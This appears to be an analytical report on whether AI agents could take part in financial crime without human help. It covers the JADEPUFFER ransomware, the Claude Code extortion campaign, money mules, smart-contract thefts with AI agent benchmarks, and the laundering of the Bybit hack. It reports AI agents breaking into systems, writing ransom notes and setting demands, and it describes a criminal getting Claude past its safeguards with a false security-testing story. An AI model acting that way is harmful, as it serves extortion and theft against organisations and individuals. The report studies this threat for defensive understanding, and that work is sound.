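Within days of the first report, the attacker returned to the same Langflow server with better software. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), published on 20 July, links the two attacks through the email address in the ransom notes. An imitator could have copied the email address from the first report, but the second attack also came from the same network address as the first.

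The new program, ENCFORGE, was finished ransomware that could lock about 180 types of file, including trained AI models and their training data. The agent failed to download ENCFORGE onto the server, so it wrote and revised a series of scripts to get around the problem and had a working version in under five and a half minutes. Clark does not say how many files ENCFORGE locked, if any, or whether a person or a model wrote it.

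ENCFORGE handled keys much better than the first attack, which left its victim almost no chance of recovery. It protects each encryption key with a second, public key built into the program, and only the holder of the matching private key can reverse this. An operator who kept the private key could restore a paying victim's files. Clark estimates that rebuilding one production model costs $75,000 to $500,000, so a victim without backups might have good reason to pay.

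The new note contained no Bitcoin address. It told victims to email a unique identifier and promised payment instructions and a key within 48 hours. It warned that the key would be deleted after seven days without contact. Clark found no payment website, no site for leaking stolen data and no function in ENCFORGE for sending data out. Payment and delivery of the key therefore depended on a person, or some other program, answering the victims' emails.

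The payment stage was better designed in the second attack, but there is no evidence that it worked, since Sysdig reports no payment in either attack. Reusing the email address may have hurt the operator, because a victim who searched for it could find Sysdig's account of the first attack, in which paying would have been useless.

### Extortion with Claude Code, 2025

A year earlier, a criminal had directed an AI agent much more closely in an extortion campaign. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a person who, in about a month, used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal gave Claude a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude scanned for vulnerable systems, helped break into them and extracted data. The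 criminal then threatened to publish the data but did not encrypt anything.

Claude did much of the extortion as well. It analysed stolen financial records to work out how much to demand from each victim, and it wrote ransom notes that cited the victim's own figures and the regulations the victim might have broken. The demands generally ran from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours and a separate contact address for each victim. Claude also drew up "profit plans" that compared extorting the organisation with selling its data or threatening individuals named in it.

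It is less clear who set the final price. Anthropic says Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions, but also that the criminal sought the money and placed the notes. It doesn't say whether the criminal changed Claude's figures, and the sample notes in its report are simulations, so they aren't evidence either way. Anthropic also doesn't say who controlled the Bitcoin wallets or whether anyone paid. Presumably the criminal would have collected any payments, since it was their scheme.

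Jacob Klein, who led Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Sysdig used the same phrase about JADEPUFFER. Both companies were describing the work up to the ransom demand, and neither documents what happened afterwards.

| Task | Claude Code campaign, 2025 | JADEPUFFER, first attack | JADEPUFFER, second attack |
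|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing victims | person set priorities, Claude scanned for openings | person, according to Clark | not stated |
| Breaking in | Claude, with a person directing | agent | agent |
| Setting the price | Claude proposed it, person's role unclear | no sum in the published note | left to email |
| Writing the note | Claude | agent | came with ENCFORGE, author unknown |
| Receiving payment | presumably the person | possibly a stranger | whoever answers the email |

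The operator of the 2025 campaign depended on Anthropic's service, and Anthropic banned the accounts involved. CyberScoop reports evidence that JADEPUFFER's operator used several models, so a ban by one company might do less to stop it. Clark says running an agent on stolen credentials would cost an attacker almost nothing, but he doesn't show that this operator did so.

### Is collecting harder for an AI than breaking in?

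JADEPUFFER's first attack might suggest this. The agent repaired a failed login in half a minute but lost the only key to the victim's files and probably gave out someone else's address. A plausible reason is that a failed login produces an error straight away, so the agent can keep trying until the error disappears, while throwing away a key produces no error. That mistake matters only days later, when a victim pays and asks for their files, and by then the agent may have stopped running.

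However, people make the same kind of mistake, as WannaCry's payment-address bug showed. Collecting a ransom is easy to get wrong, whether a person or an AI writes the code, because attackers can't fully test it without a paying victim.

Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, blames the operator. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes him as saying that the operator appeared unskilled because they let the agent encrypt a system without making sure that it stored the keys or that the ransom note gave the operator's own Bitcoin address. The second attack gives this view some support, because the problem with the keys disappeared within weeks, which would be odd if current agents were unable to handle them. It was also careless to return to a server that Sysdig had just written about and that may have been a decoy.

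But the second attack doesn't show that the agent had learned to collect, because a human may have taken back the part of the job it did badly. The improvement came from a ready-made program, which a person may have written or bought, and the operator replaced the Bitcoin address with a mailbox. To decide who was to blame for the mistakes in the first attack, we would need to see the agent's instructions. If they told it to save the key and use a particular wallet, the agent failed. If they told it only to extort the victim, the operator left out details that a more careful criminal would have specified, and the agent didn't make up for the omission.

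On balance, a careless operator is the better explanation, and the case is poor evidence of a lasting limit on what AI can do. Anyone can create a Bitcoin address with ordinary software, without permission. Claude was already tailoring ransom amounts and threats to individual victims in 2025, and a language model can easily reply to a victim's emails. On the scale used for other stages, a human was *used* in these operations for setup and perhaps to collect payment, but the operations don't show that a human was *needed* for either role. The victim must still decide to pay, and the next victim has little reason to pay an unknown extortionist whose last victim could not have recovered anything.

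## Emptying bank accounts: money mules

A ransom demand brings in money only if the victim decides to pay, but a thief with a customer's banking password can log in and send the money himself. The bank can usually take the money back, so thieves have long passed it through the accounts of money mules. Around 2011, Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley argued in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that a shortage of mules limited this kind of theft far more than any shortage of passwords.

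### Why a stolen password is not enough

Their argument begins with the refunds that banks give fraud victims. In the United States, a Federal Reserve rule called Regulation E limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the customer reports it promptly, and most banks refund the whole amount.

If a password were enough to move money irreversibly and without a trace, any customer could defraud her own bank. She could send her savings to a second account that she secretly controlled, report a theft and collect a refund, doubling her money. Banks promise refunds to all their customers and stay in business, so Florêncio and Herley infer that this fraud must be very hard. To make it hard, a bank has to be able to reverse any transfer that a customer can later deny making.

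An online transfer takes only a password, which someone may have stolen, so a customer can easily deny having made it, and the bank can reverse it. A Western Union payment is final, so the customer has to appear in person, show identification and sign for it. Cash machine withdrawals are also final, but they require a card and a PIN, used in front of a camera. A thief who has only a password is therefore limited to transfers that the bank can reverse.

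A thief might try taking amounts too small to notice. Stealing $10,000 in transfers of $10 takes 1,000 transfers. If the victims have a chance *p* of noticing each one, the chance that they miss them all is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance is above one half only if *p* is below about 0.07%, or one transfer in 1,400.

Reversal worked fairly well in practice, but not always. In five thefts from small organisations that Florêncio and Herley list from the journalist Brian Krebs's reporting, banks blocked or recovered about $4 million of the $5 million involved. Refunds to customers are also weaker evidence that transfers are reversible than they seem, because a bank can tolerate some irreversible transfers as long as few customers are willing to commit fraud in their own names.

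### A $9,000 transfer

A mule helps a thief keep stolen money by accepting a transfer that the bank can reverse and sending one that it can't. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief uses a stolen password to send $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule's. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends $8,100 to the thief, for instance by Western Union. When the fraud is discovered, the bank refunds the victim and takes $9,000 back from the mule, who loses $8,100.

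| | Before discovery | After full reversal | If the mule can repay only 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Bank | $0 | $0 | −$6,300 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 | −$1,800 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

After a full reversal, the mule has lost exactly what the thief gained. Florêncio and Herley conclude that the thief has really robbed the mule. He needed the victim's money only to make the mule's task look genuine and to keep funds in the mule's account long enough for the mule to send them on.

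This holds for mules who can repay. *Phishing and Money Mules*, a 2010 companion paper by the same researchers, acknowledges that a typical mule has little money and suggests that banks recover about 30%, a figure borrowed from fraudulent cheques. The last column of the table applies that rate to the $9,000 example. The mule may still owe the rest, but in the meantime the bank's loss is far larger than the mule's.

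### The evidence that mules were scarce

If each theft needs a mule, a shortage of mules would leave most stolen passwords unused. Florêncio and Herley found signs of this in the prices on criminal markets, where sellers offered bank credentials for at most about 5% of the money in the accounts. One seller asked $500 for accounts holding $10 million. They argue that nobody would give up 95% of the value if he could easily empty the accounts himself.

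Passwords were also plentiful. Researchers studying Torpig, one network of infected computers, found 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled one transfer. At one transfer per mule, using each of Torpig's passwords once would have taken about 300,000 mules a year.

Florêncio and Herley quote a 2010 report in which Cisco, a networking and security vendor, estimated that thieves might hold up to 10,000 stolen credentials for each one that mules could handle. This is the most striking figure but also the weakest, because it is a vendor's upper estimate and Florêncio and Herley don't explain how Cisco reached it.

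The price evidence is also questionable. Florêncio and Herley themselves warn that nobody had documented a completed sale on these markets, where cheating was common. In earlier work they had blamed the cheating for the low prices, so a stolen password may be cheap because the buyer doubts that it works.

Thieves' choice of targets is better evidence of a mule shortage. The 2010 paper notes that the four largest US financial firms by assets under management together drew less than 1% of phishing attacks in 2007, while 40% of phishing sites targeted PayPal. One of the four, Fidelity, managed $1.3 trillion, about a hundred times the value of PayPal's transactions for the year. The researchers attribute the difference to how much harder it was to get money out of Fidelity. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a phishing email sent at random may also have been more likely to reach a PayPal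 user. A shortage of mules around 2010 seems likely, but nobody measured how severe it was.

### Payment that is part of a lie

Intruders can rely on deception after the break-in too, even when they pay for help. The mule in the $9,000 example earns a commission, but the recruiter presents it as wages for an invented job, such as "clearing agent" for a foreign firm or "secret shopper".

Under the test used earlier, a motive counts if the person would stop without it. This mule would probably not bother without the commission, and a mule with savings would certainly stop without the false story, since nobody knowingly gives up $8,100 to earn $900. Both motives therefore count, but even the payment is partly false, because the reversal also takes back the $900.

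The answer is different for a mule with an empty account and no property, who can spend the $900 and leave the bank with the debt. Such a person might take the job even if it were described honestly, provided the risk of prosecution seemed small. Kingston, Cooper and colleagues, who combined interviews with UK credit data, found that almost two-thirds of identified mules were in the three lowest income bands. That is consistent with payment alone being enough to recruit some people, though poverty also makes people easier to deceive.

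### What moves mules in practice

Police totals don't show how common each motive is. The European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* reports that an international campaign in 2023 identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, but it doesn't sort the mules by what they knew.

Researchers often classify mules by how much they know, using a scale from the FBI. *Unwitting* mules don't know that they are doing anything illegal, *witting* mules ignore obvious warning signs, and *complicit* mules know that they are breaking the law. The UK Home Office adds *unknowing* mules, whose accounts criminals use without their knowledge, bypassing the account holder.

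The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study the Home Office commissioned from the polling company Ipsos. The researchers surveyed 208 people who had said they would be willing to move money in hypothetical cases, 99 of whom had actually done so.

| What respondents had done in the past five years | Share of all 208 |
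|---|---|
| Moved money as an unpaid favour | 32% |
| Moved money for payment | 29% |
| Gave access to an online account for payment | 21% |
| Gave access to a bank card for payment | 21% |
| Moved money because someone made them | 18% |

Respondents could report more than one activity. The answers total 251, the number of activities the researchers counted among the 99 mules, so presumably only the mules gave them. If so, about two-thirds of the mules had moved money as an unpaid favour, and more than a third had done it at least once because someone made them.

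Some mules move money as a favour rather than for commission. In 80% of the activities, a friend, partner or relative made the request, though some of these relationships existed only online. Mules who trusted the person asking often saw no reason to check. One interviewee turned down payment for helping a colleague.

These figures can't be read as shares of all mules. The sample was not representative, and the item about favours did not mention crime, so it may have counted innocent transfers. The survey also recorded what people did more clearly than what they knew. All nine mules the researchers interviewed had been unwitting, but the study excluded anyone facing prosecution, and mules who knew what they were doing have little reason to volunteer. There is still no reliable estimate of how many mules are deceived, complicit or threatened.

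Mules' motives can also change after they start. Interviewees described recruiters who answered doubts with reassurance and then, if that failed, with threats. One mule who tried to leave received a picture of their passport and address. Another had started because her abusive partner, who had cut her off from her friends, promised she would be paid. She could stop only when she left him. Deception, payment and coercion all helped keep her involved.

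Mules also fare better than the $9,000 example implies. Only 19% of the 99 said they had paid back lost money, 13% said they had lost a bank account, and 30% said nothing had happened. Some may not have faced consequences yet, and others may have moved money that nobody tried to recover. But a mule who keeps the commission and hears no more about it has been paid, regardless of what the recruiter told them.

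Police cases from Singapore show more knowing participation. According to The Star's *Singapore to charge 17 suspects in scam-related offences* (2025), police took four days to arrest 38 people who had allegedly sold or rented their accounts to criminals. But criminals cheat knowing helpers too, so a recruiter needs to make a believable offer of money but doesn't always need to pay it. The Star's *41 suspected money mules in Singapore to be charged* (2025) reports that many of the suspects expected up to $9,000, presumably in Singapore dollars, for access to their accounts and never received it. Kingston and colleagues' interviewees in Britain got £25 to £250 per transaction when they were paid at all.

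Criminals still recruit couriers with false jobs. In October 2026, Latvian police detained a courier born in 1959 who had collected cash from fraud victims, according to Daily Baltic's *Police arrest 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October* (2026). He said that a foreign company had offered him the work and that he had never met his employer, though a suspect has an obvious reason to claim he was deceived. But the police also said that he took his instructions by phone or messaging app, so the recruiter could remotely direct a man carrying cash across borders.

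An AI could presumably send such instructions too. Ifrim (2026), a trade journalist writing in The Paypers, says mule recruitment has already moved to automated systems with AI-driven bots, but there is no good measurement of how often bots recruit mules or how well they do it.

### Instant payments

Florêncio and Herley limited their claims to US consumer accounts. Small businesses did not have the same legal right to a refund, and the way money moves has changed a lot since then.

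Many thieves now get the account holder to make the transfer. RUSI's *Following the Fraud* explains that in authorised push payment fraud, the victim sends money to a seemingly genuine payee, often into a mule's account. The argument about disowned transfers doesn't apply directly, because no one has stolen a password, but the thief still needs an account to receive the money.

The money also moves on faster. RUSI, a London security think tank, used Lloyds Bank data to study known mules. *Following the Fraud* (2025), AML Analytics' summary of the study, reports that 57% of the money left through Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system, and 28% was gone within 15 minutes.

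Instant transfers change the mule's job. Sending $8,100 by Western Union meant going to a counter, showing identification and signing. A mule today can hand over a login or a bank card and leave the rest to the gang, as the account sellers in Singapore allegedly did. The gang still needs an account in somebody's name, but that person may decide only once, at the start, and never see the individual transfers.

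A fast transfer isn't always final, though. In RUSI's data, most of the money was still in the mule's account after 15 minutes. Help Net Security's *5,811 arrests, $293 million seized over social engineering scams* (2026) describes an Interpol system that freezes suspicious transfers before they settle. Police in Singapore and Oman used it to stop a $6.6 million payment during a four-month operation in which investigators also froze 31,014 bank accounts. Thieves still have to get the money out before somebody notices, and they now do so in minutes or hours instead of days.

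### Accounts in false names

A thief could avoid recruiting anyone by opening the receiving account himself under a false name. Florêncio and Herley thought this too expensive to do in bulk. US banks at the time required an official identity document, a Social Security number and a visit to a branch, which usually had cameras. Banks also froze accounts soon after fraudulent money arrived, so the thief would have needed a constant supply of new ones.

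Where accounts can be opened online, a criminal can apply without visiting a branch, using a stolen identity or a synthetic one that combines real and invented details and is backed by forged documents. The criminal then doesn't need a mule but still has to pass the bank's identity check. This means deceiving a bank employee instead of a mule, unless software does the check, in which case there may be no human decision involved.

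Kingston and colleagues started with 94,000 UK mule records from six years and had 72,000 left after removing synthetic and duplicate accounts. Synthetic identities therefore made up at most 23% of the records, and probably less, since some of the removed accounts were duplicates. Their true share of mule accounts could be higher if banks are worse at spotting synthetic customers than real ones. The remaining 72,000 may also include people whose identities criminals had stolen.

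One gang moved in the opposite direction, from stolen identities to real people. The Brussels Times' *Spain arrests dozen suspects in scheme abusing Ukrainian refugee women* reports that it first opened bank accounts with the personal data of Spanish citizens. Later it recruited Ukrainian women who had temporary protection in Spain, took them to open accounts, and sent them home soon after. Police identified 55 victims, whom investigators described as extremely vulnerable and under the suspects' control. The report doesn't explain the change, but the gang probably wouldn't have paid for the travel if stolen data had worked as well. It kept using stolen identities for some of the online gambling accounts through which it made its profit. This suggests that stolen identities passed only some companies' checks.

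Weak checks may be concentrated at a few firms. According to AML Analytics' summary of RUSI's data, one digital firm handled 20% of the transfers. Better checks there would disrupt a large share of the trade for a while, although criminals could presumably move to another provider.

So far, faster payments and false identities have mostly changed how criminals recruit mules and what they ask of them. Mules are now more *used* than *needed*, in the sense given earlier, because a substitute sometimes works. This was already nearly true in 2011, but the substitute was much more expensive then.

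The number of mules a thief needs may have fallen more sharply. Krebs estimated around 2010 that each mule was worth slightly less than $10,000 to a gang. That still seems about right for some groups. Eurojust (2025), the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, described a group that recruited hundreds of mules and made at least €3 million, or about €10,000 per mule if there were 300. But SC Media's *Spanish police dismantle €140 million investment fraud and BEC cybercrime ring* (2026) describes a network with 67 outside mules, at least 800 bank accounts and 120 business accounts. Investigators confirmed that $107 million had passed through it, or $1.6 million per mule. Business accounts probably explain much of the difference, because a large payment to a company looks less suspicious.

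Moving $1 billion would take about 100,000 mules at Krebs's rate and a little over 600 at the Spanish rate. Even 600 people would be hard to recruit without any of them alerting a bank or the police. Police discovered the Spanish network after noticing signs of laundering in 19 companies. No bank can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer, so a thief who steals cryptocurrency avoids much of this difficulty until he wants to exchange it for ordinary money.

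## Stealing and converting cryptocurrency: Poly Network and Bybit

Few landlords or power companies accept cryptocurrency, so someone who steals it usually has to find somebody willing to exchange it. In August 2021 a hacker took about $610 million from a service called Poly Network without anyone's help, and then returned it. In February 2025 North Korean hackers with many helpers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, which has recovered or frozen only about 5% of the money.

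### Theft from a smart contract

A blockchain is a public ledger of who owns which coins, and many computers keep identical copies of it. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that holds coins and pays them out under fixed rules. Smart contracts run exchanges and lending services. Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI agents on smart contracts in a project backed by Anthropic. They note that the code is public and that software handles every trade and loan without human involvement.

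If the rules contain a mistake, an outsider can get the program to pay out money it should not. Xiao and colleagues report that in November 2025 an attacker withdrew over $120 million of other people's money from the trading service Balancer because its code rounded some numbers in the wrong direction. The attacker did not need anyone at Balancer to approve a transfer, believe a lie or give in to a threat.

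A blockchain has no bank to reverse a payment, and often the developers can't repair the program either. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 541 real thefts from smart contracts, and developers could replace the contract's code in only 153 of them.

Contract flaws are only one way to steal cryptocurrency, and perhaps not the main one. The security firm CertiK counted $268.2 million in losses for November 2026 (Rivas, 2026, *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*). Thieves took $207.6 million of that by breaching wallets, which hold the keys that authorise payments, so contract flaws account for at most 23% of the month's losses. A wallet breach can also be purely technical, but a person often holds the keys, and a thief can deceive that person.

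### Poly Network, 2021

Poly Network let users move tokens between blockchains. On 10 August 2021 a hacker exploited a mistake in how two of its contracts managed access rights, according to CertiK, and took about $610 million. Threatpost reported that the coins went to three addresses that anyone could watch: $264.8 million on Ethereum, $250.8 million on Binance Smart Chain and $85 million on Polygon.

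The hacker began returning small amounts the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hacker behind $600M Poly Network theft returns stolen cryptocurrency* (2021). Poly Network offered a $500,000 reward, but the hacker said they would not claim it. By 13 August, Fortune (2021) was describing nearly all the money as returned, but Tom's Hardware's *$600M Crypto Hacker Returns Final $141 Million* shows that almost a quarter of it came back later. Poly Network had all of it by 23 August.

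The hacker claimed to have done it "for fun". Blockworks' *Poly Network Hacker Returns $600 Million, Offered $500,000 Bug Bounty* describes a debate among specialists over whether the hacker was ethically exposing a flaw or was a thief who found the sum too hard to launder. Turning down the $500,000 fits the first explanation, but a thief might also have refused it for fear that collecting it would reveal their identity. The early start of the returns fits both explanations, because an ethical hacker would want to give the money back quickly, and so might a thief who saw the industry watching three addresses.

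Only the hacker knows whether they would have kept the money if they could have spent it safely. The Poly Network case shows that an attacker can steal $610 million through one flaw without any victim making a decision. It is only weak evidence that nobody can convert such a sum, and the Bybit thieves later converted much more.

### AI agents and simulated thefts

The break-in needs no human victim, so it suits an AI agent. In December 2025 Xiao and colleagues published a test built from 405 contracts that real thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, they made a private copy of the blockchain from an earlier moment and gave an agent the contract's code, some programming tools and an hour. The agent succeeded if it gained at least 0.1 of the blockchain's own coin. Ten models together succeeded on 207 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

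Accounts of some of these thefts might have been in the models' training data, so Xiao and colleagues looked separately at contracts that thieves had exploited after that data ended. Three models took up to $4.6 million from 19 of 34 such contracts, although two contracts accounted for 92% of that.

Both tests used contracts with a known flaw, so the researchers also ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws to see whether they could find new ones. Both models found two, worth $3,694 in simulation. Running one of the models, GPT-5, on every contract cost $3,476, an average of $1.22 each, which left a simulated profit of $218. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, an unrelated attacker used it to steal about $1,000.

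Later tests disagree about how well agents do on real incidents.

| Test | What the agents worked on | Simulated result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, December 2025 | 34 contracts with recent known thefts | 19 exploited, up to $4.6 million | not comparable |
| Xiao and colleagues, December 2025 | 2,849 contracts with no known flaw | 2 exploited, $3,694 | $1.22 per attempt |
| *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), March 2026 | 22 real incidents, six hours each | none exploited in 110 attempts | not comparable |
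| Huang and colleagues, June 2026 | 200 past thefts, with the type and location of the flaw given | $57.4 million for the best agent | $2.39 per case |

The hints probably explain much of the gap between the 2026 results. Huang and colleagues told their agents which function contained the flaw and what kind it was. The agents in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* mostly spent their time reading code without settling on a plan. The models also differed, and some of the 200 thefts were old enough that accounts of them may have been in a model's training data. Neither zero nor $57.4 million is a reliable estimate of what an agent would steal on its own.

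None of these experiments measured conversion. Xiao and colleagues did not use a live blockchain, and their agents began each run with a million coins of the blockchain's own currency. Few thieves have that much, though a real attacker can sometimes borrow the coins for the length of one transaction. The scoring required the agent to swap whatever it stole into that main currency, a useful precaution because stolen tokens can be nearly worthless. White's *Fusionist exploited for $1.87 million* describes an attacker who created about 10 quadrillion tokens of a gaming project and got between $1 million and $1.9 million for them while their price collapsed. But the experiment stopped once the agent held the main currency, so it did not test whether anyone would accept the coins or freeze them.

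Investigators suspect that thieves already use AI in real attacks. Two thefts in April 2026 took almost $600 million, and an investigator at the tracing firm TRM Labs thought it highly likely that AI had helped the attackers, who were probably North Korean. Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink* reports that this was inferred from the thefts' sophistication and a sudden rise in the number of thefts. Investigators had no direct evidence of the tools used.

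### Where Bybit's money went

Only the later stages of the Bybit theft matter here, because it did not begin as a purely technical intrusion. According to Gulf News' *Bybit sues North Korea and Lazarus Group over $1.5 billion crypto hack*, the hackers compromised one of Bybit's suppliers and changed the destination of a transfer. Bybit itself then sent them about 401,000 ether, the main coin of the Ethereum blockchain.

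Five days later, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) warned that the thieves were moving fast and had already converted some of the ether into bitcoin and other coins, spread across thousands of addresses. The FBI published a list of addresses and asked exchanges and other firms to block any money connected with them.

Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, gave percentages that ForkLog reproduced. Applied to his total of $1.4 billion, they come to roughly these sums:

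| State of the money, 21 April 2025 | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Still traceable | 68.57% | $960 million |
| Lost to tracing | 27.59% | $386 million |
| Frozen | 3.84% | $54 million |

Tracing the stolen money did little to recover it. By August 2026, Bybit (2026) had recovered about $48.4 million, and a further $30.5 million was frozen at exchanges and custodians. An editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster, says that North Korea has converted all the stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money. That can't be quite right, because some was recovered or frozen, and in August 2026 a US court was still ordering unidentified holders not to move some of the coins. But no published figure contradicts the claim that North Korea converted most of the cryptocurrency.

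Some of the coins passed through mixers, which pool many people's coins to hide who owns which, and through services that swap one cryptocurrency for another. According to The Record, investigators believe one of these, eXch, laundered much of the Bybit money. German police closed eXch on 30 April 2025, 68 days after the theft and one day before its operators had planned to close it themselves. FIOD, the Dutch financial crime agency that worked with them, said over €34 million in cryptocurrency was seized. German and Swiss authorities later disrupted a second service, Cryptomixer, by which time the thieves had presumably finished using both.

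Some of the other services that ForkLog lists are largely smart contracts, so no employee decides whether to accept a transfer, and the thieves could bypass people at this point. But to get dollars or yuan, they needed somebody who had the money to hand it over.

The fullest public account of these people is *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 governments that monitors the UN sanctions on North Korea. It describes how the country relies on North Koreans living abroad and on foreign helpers in countries including China, Russia, Cambodia and the United Arab Emirates. The team also found that North Korea had used at least 15 Chinese banks to launder money from cryptocurrency thefts or from its IT workers abroad.

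BeInCrypto reports that the team named several Chinese traders, including two people at Shenzhen Chain Element Network Technology, and accused them of supplying false identity documents and helping to launder money. The team also implicated Russian intermediaries in selling about $60 million, or 4%, of the funds stolen from Bybit. Little is publicly known about who converted the rest.

Huione Pay, a Cambodian payment company, was another important channel, but The Korea Daily's *North Korea used Cambodian platform to launder $2.84B in cryptocurrency* seems to greatly overstate how much it handled. The $2.84 billion is exactly the sum of the monitoring team's estimates of everything North Korea stole, $1.19 billion in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Huione Pay's share is unknown.

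### The launderers and their fees

Thieves without state backing can find such helpers too. Chainalysis estimates that Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion of criminal cryptocurrency in 2025, about a fifth of all it could identify. The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* describes networks that advertise in Telegram groups. They rely on "guarantee" platforms, marketplaces that hold a customer's money until the launderer has done the job.

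The guarantee platforms solve a trust problem that ransomware gangs also have with their victims. A thief who hands $1 million to a stranger can't go to court if the stranger disappears. When a third party holds the money, the two sides need little trust in each other and never have to meet. An AI agent could use such a marketplace about as easily as a person could, unless the launderer insisted on knowing who the customer was.

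TodayOnChain's *Chinese-Language Networks Now Drive 20% of Crypto Money Laundering* lists the six kinds of laundering service that Chainalysis distinguishes. They include informal currency traders, gambling services and teams of money mules, so a thief who avoids mules when he steals cryptocurrency may end up paying for them when he sells it. Much of the ordinary money used to buy it comes from people with no part in the theft. Peña Gholam, in *Chainalysis*, reports that wealthy individuals evading China's limits on taking money abroad provide liquidity for the networks. They have yuan and want cryptocurrency outside China, which the thief has to sell.

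On Chainalysis's figures, the networks moved about $44 million a day, so the Bybit haul equalled 34 days of their business. A Senate Banking Committee document quotes a TRM Labs estimate of over $100 billion for the same kind of network, six times as much. On that estimate, the haul would equal about five or six days of business. The two firms must be defining these networks very differently. On either estimate, a thief with $1.5 billion would be a very large customer, but one the networks could conceivably handle.

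Launderers' fees are much harder to establish than the volumes they move. Investigators can follow coins on a public ledger, but the commission is often hidden in the exchange rate a broker offers, and the FBI's alert on Bybit gives no figure. If the launderers had charged 10%, as the money mule did in the earlier example, the Bybit thieves would have paid $150 million and kept $1.35 billion. At 50%, they would still have kept $750 million.

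A thief who steals small amounts has less margin to cover laundering fees. In the experiment with GPT-5, the average exploit brought in $1,847 and cost $1,738 to find, so a laundering fee of 6% would have turned the profit into a loss.

### Who can still refuse

An exchange that holds customers' coins can freeze an account, and it usually has a bank that expects it to check where money comes from. More than 28 exchanges and custodians have frozen money stolen from Bybit. The $30.5 million they hold understates their effect, because launderers have been using exchanges less. CoinGeek quotes Chainalysis as saying this is "potentially because exchanges can freeze funds." Launderers seem to have taken most of that business to people who ask fewer questions about the source of the money.

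A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, normally one dollar. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest, can make their tokens at a particular address unusable, whoever controls the address. Because so few companies issue widely accepted stablecoins, they come closer than anyone else in this trade to being a chokepoint. But an issuer can act only while the thief holds its tokens, and only if someone has connected the address to a crime. Nobody can disable bitcoin or ether in this way, and the Bybit thieves took ether.

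Over-the-counter brokers, who trade directly with customers instead of through an exchange, have the most direct chance to refuse stolen funds, but they have the least reason to because they earn their living by accepting them. A thief who wants a large amount of ordinary money needs a broker or someone similar, but can replace any particular one, so action against one broker has limited effect. After governments acted against Huione, its vendors moved to other platforms, according to BeInCrypto.

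Defenders can pay people too. Bybit offered strangers bounties for tracing the stolen coins and helping exchanges freeze them. The amounts recovered suggest that the thieves, who paid launderers, were still more successful than Bybit.

### Buying without converting

An AI agent might avoid all of these people by stealing cryptocurrency and spending it only with sellers who accept it. This is the strongest argument that an AI could bypass humans at the money stage, and it is largely correct for small digital purchases.

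Agents already make such purchases. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, a test by the company BlockRun, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 AI models money to buy information for financial decisions. The agents paid in USDC, Circle's stablecoin, using a system that lets a program pay for each web request when making it. No one on either side has to approve the sale.

Nine of the 12 agents fell for a dishonest seller's trap at least once, usually by paying twice or paying more than the listed price. No bank can reverse these payments, which helps a thief keep stolen money but also leaves a cheated thief without a refund. Still, three models completed 79 of 80 payment tasks without a payment or budget error, so being cheated seems likely to cost an agent some money but not to stop it.

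Some firms also rent out servers for cryptocurrency, which can buy heavy goods too. The monitoring team found that North Korean officials had used stablecoins in deals for military equipment and for copper, which is used in ammunition. Paying in stablecoins removed banks from these deals, but they still involved human buyers, sellers and shippers, and a state to take delivery.

The argument weakens as the sums grow, because the seller must pay its own bills in ordinary money. A server firm might have sales of $5 million a year and spend $4 million of that on electricity, wages and equipment. If an agent accounts for $50,000 of those sales and pays in coins, the owner can keep the coins as part of her profit, as she could with any amount up to $1 million. If the agent wants $20 million of extra capacity, the firm will have about $16 million of new bills, and it will need an exchange or a broker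 to pay most of them. The agent has then passed the job of converting the coins to the seller, along with the risk that somebody freezes them.

The limit in this example is the seller's profit plus whatever her suppliers will accept in cryptocurrency. An agent could spread its orders over many sellers, but spending $1 billion a year would take a thousand firms like this one, each taking its whole profit in cryptocurrency from the same hidden customer. The actual limit depends on profit margins and on how many suppliers take cryptocurrency, and nobody seems to have measured it. An agent could probably spend thousands of dollars this way easily, but spending hundreds of millions would almost certainly force someone to convert the cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

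The agent would also need enough coins that sellers would accept. In Huang and colleagues' collection of smart contract thefts from 2020 to 2026, the median theft brought in $49,000 and the total was $1.1 billion, less than Bybit lost in one day. Raising $100 million would take about 2,000 thefts of the median size, nearly four times as many as the collection contains. A single huge theft would be quicker, but within days every large exchange would have a list of the addresses holding the stolen coins, and a seller who accepted them might be unable to spend them either.

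## Renting servers: bulletproof hosts and identity checks

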